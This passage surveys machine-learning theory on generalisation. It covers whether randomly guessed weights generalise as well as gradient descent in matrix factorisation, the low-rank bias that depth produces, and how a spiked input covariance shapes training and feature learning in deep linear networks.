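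Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) answer the question in their title, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, for some matrix factorisations, and the answer depends on the shape of the network. They fit a low-rank target matrix from linear measurements, and accept a random draw of the weights when its training loss is below a fixed tolerance. The generalisation loss is the mean squared error on measurements orthogonal to those used in training.

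As the hidden width h of a factorisation goes to infinity, guessing random weights until they fit the training data becomes no better than chance. The probability that an accepted draw has a low generalisation loss approaches the probability for a single draw made without looking at the data. The theorem assumes that the depth and the size of the product matrix stay fixed, and that the random weights are scaled so that the entries of the product keep their typical size. For Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√h.

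This happens because each entry of the product is a sum over many hidden units, so by a central-limit argument the entries become independent Gaussian variables. Measurements of such a matrix in orthogonal directions are independent, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about measurements orthogonal to them. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the rank-one solution has 4 in the missing entry, but in accepted draws from a very wide network that entry would be centred on zero, as if nothing had been observed. The theorem also covers antisymmetric activations such as tanh, which keep the entries uncorrelated.

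Gradient descent does not have this problem. In Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' recovery theorem for two linear factors, its probability of success approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues combine the two theorems into what they believe is the first proof that gradient descent can generalise where guessing fails.

### Why depth helps guessing

Greater depth, by contrast, makes poor generalisation less likely. Alexander and colleagues assume a linear network, a target of rank one and norm one, and measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank two. They draw Gaussian weights, rescale each draw so that the product of the weight matrices has norm one, and accept the draw if its training loss is below a tolerance. The probability that an accepted draw has a generalisation loss above a constant times that tolerance is of order 1/N, where N is the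 depth.

The proof has three steps:

1. The product of the N − 2 square matrices in the middle of the network, after rescaling, is close to rank one, except with a probability that falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying by the outer layers preserves this closeness, except with probability of order 1/N.
2. If a nearly rank-one matrix fits the measurements, its difference from the target has rank close to two. The isometry property then requires that difference to be small.
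3. A draw can therefore fit the data and still be far from the target only with probability of order 1/N. Dividing by the probability of fitting the data at all gives the failure rate among accepted draws.

A product of many random layer matrices is nearly rank one because each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. For 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, known growth rates imply that each extra layer typically shrinks the ratio of the second singular value to the first by about 13%, so the ratio is around a quarter after 10 layers and 0.001 after 50. For 100 × 100 matrices, each layer shrinks the ratio by only 0.5%, so a wider network needs to be much deeper before its random products are close to rank one.

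Alexander and colleagues ran both comparisons on 5 × 5 targets of rank one, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting. Such a target has 25 entries but only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements can determine it even though they leave ten directions of the matrix unobserved. At depth 2, guessing got worse as the width increased, until it was no better than a single random draw, while gradient descent generalised well at every width. With the width fixed at five and the product normalised, guessing improved as the depth increased up to ten, and its performance approached that of gradient descent.

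These trends held for linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations, although gradient descent did less well with Leaky ReLU, which neither theorem covers. The experiments did not include ordinary ReLU because it produced so many zeros that guessing almost never fitted the data. They stopped at depth ten because vanishing gradients made gradient descent too slow.

Alexander and colleagues list several limits:

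- Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so they say something only when the width or the depth is large enough.
- The width theorem fixes the training tolerance in advance. It does not exclude the possibility that, at each finite width, a much smaller tolerance would make guessing generalise. They rule this out only under much stricter assumptions.
- The depth theorem needs a linear network and a rank-one target, and it normalises the weights, whereas the width theorem does not.
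- The only guarantee they could use for gradient descent with finite steps and ordinary random initialisation covers two linear factors.

### Low rank before any training

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, had already proposed that depth biases a network towards low rank before training begins. They conjecture that the share of weight settings that give representations of low effective rank grows with depth, so most ways of searching for a fit will tend to find such a setting. For linear networks with Gaussian weights, they prove that adding a layer cannot raise the effective rank of the product of the weight matrices, in the limit where all the matrices become infinitely large. Alexander and colleagues take a different limit, in which the hidden layers widen but the input and output sizes stay fixed.

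In 4,096 random draws of networks with 32 × 32 layers, the effective rank of the representations fell steadily from depth 1 to depth 16, with and without ReLU activations. Huh and colleagues then fitted linear networks by stochastic gradient descent, momentum, Adam, a second-order method and an evolutionary search. Deeper networks found solutions with lower effective rank under every method. The best of 100,000 random draws showed the same trend, although these draws did not reach zero training loss.

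The starting weights alone do not explain the result. When Huh and colleagues started shallow networks from matrix products with the same distribution as those of a 32-layer network, the shallow networks still ended at a higher effective rank than the deep ones. This fits the singular-value equation for gradient flow, in which depth slows the growth of small singular values whatever the initial product. Depth therefore favours low rank both through the distribution of random products and through training.

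Whether the bias lowers test error depends on the target. In one regression task, networks of depth 4 and 8 generalised better than shallower and deeper ones, although all fitted the training data. Deep ReLU networks had trouble fitting high-rank linear functions. Their final training loss rose with depth and with the rank of the function, while shallow networks reached zero. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings without removing the effect, but they could not rule out poor optimisation as the cause.

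Extra linear depth has also been tested in image classifiers by replacing each layer's weights with a product of several matrices, which leaves the set of functions the network can represent unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a small convolutional network improved from 57.0% accuracy to 61.2% with two factors per layer and 63.5% with four, then fell back to 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, doubling the number of factors raised the accuracy of the 8-layer AlexNet by 1.8 points but that of an 18-layer residual network by only 0.4. Networks with 34 or more layers did not improve. The low-rank bias seems to help up to a point, after which more of it reduces accuracy.

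### When the data have a preferred direction

Low-rank structure can also lie in the inputs. Two studies from 2026 use a simple model where the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, where the variance is 1 + ρ. The strength of the spike is ρ, and the alignment A is the cosine of the angle between the spike and the true weight vector.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, derived the test error of a two-layer linear network trained from infinitesimal weights on labels without noise. If the numbers of inputs d and examples n go to infinity with the ratio r = n/d below 1, the error is

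(1 − r) · [1 − A² · (1 − (1 + ρ)/(1 + rρ)²)].

The labels also vary more when the spike aligns with the target, so Watanabe and colleagues divide by their variance, 1 + ρA². With three inputs per example and ρ = 20, the relative error is

- 0.67 for A = 0
- 0.093 for A = 0.5
- 0.011 for A = 1.

A spike orthogonal to the target gives no benefit, since 0.67 is also the error without a spike.

This improvement comes from the data, not the second layer, which changes the path of training but not its end point. The model first learns the direction in which the inputs correlate most with the labels, and its weights then turn towards the true weights. For ρ = 20 and A = 0.3, the first direction is 64° from the true weights, but learning it removes about 70% of the training loss when data are unlimited. The weights turn only if the spike is neither parallel nor orthogonal to the true weights. A stronger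 or better-aligned spike shortens the first phase. The second phase takes longer when the variance in the remaining direction is small.

Training can change the prediction itself if a ridge penalty keeps the model from fitting the data exactly. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, take one gradient step in an infinitely wide deep linear network, then use the hidden representations of layer l for ridge regression. Before the step, the inner products between these representations form the same matrix K as those of the inputs, divided by d. The step changes it to

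K + (η² D_l/n²) · K y yᵀ K, with D_l = l(l + 1)(2l + 1)/6,

where y contains the labels and η is the step size. The added term has rank one and points towards the labels. Its size grows quickly with depth, as D_l is 1 in the first layer and 385 in the tenth.

Ridge regression on the new representations gives the original ridge prediction multiplied by a single number c ≥ 1, which partly undoes the shrinkage caused by the penalty. Without a penalty, c is exactly 1, so the learned features make no difference to a model that fits the data. If K has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and the penalty is 1, ridge regression multiplies the fit along the two directions by 0.91 and 0.5. Multiplying both by c = 1.1 restores the strong direction almost fully but leaves the weak one at 0.55. The rescaling lowers the bias of the prediction but amplifies noise.

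For c to stay above 1 as the dimension grows, η²l³ must grow at least in proportion to d, which requires a large step or a deep layer. Bhandarkar and Hanin then prove that the learned features can beat ridge regression on the raw inputs, even with the best penalty for the raw inputs, if

(1 + rρ)²/(ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − r)²) < A²/σ² < (1 + rρ)³/(ρ(1 + ρ)(1 − r)³),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With five inputs per example, a spike of strength 10 requires A²/σ² to be between 0.13 and 0.48. A spike of strength 1 requires it to be between 1.1 and 1.7, which is impossible at σ² = 1 because A² cannot exceed 1. As the spike grows, the lower limit approaches 0.06 and the upper limit disappears.

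If the inputs have no spike, or the spike is orthogonal to the target, the learned features do no better than the best ridge regression on the raw inputs, whatever the step size, layer or penalty. The theorem covers only the first gradient step, so it does not show whether longer training would change this.
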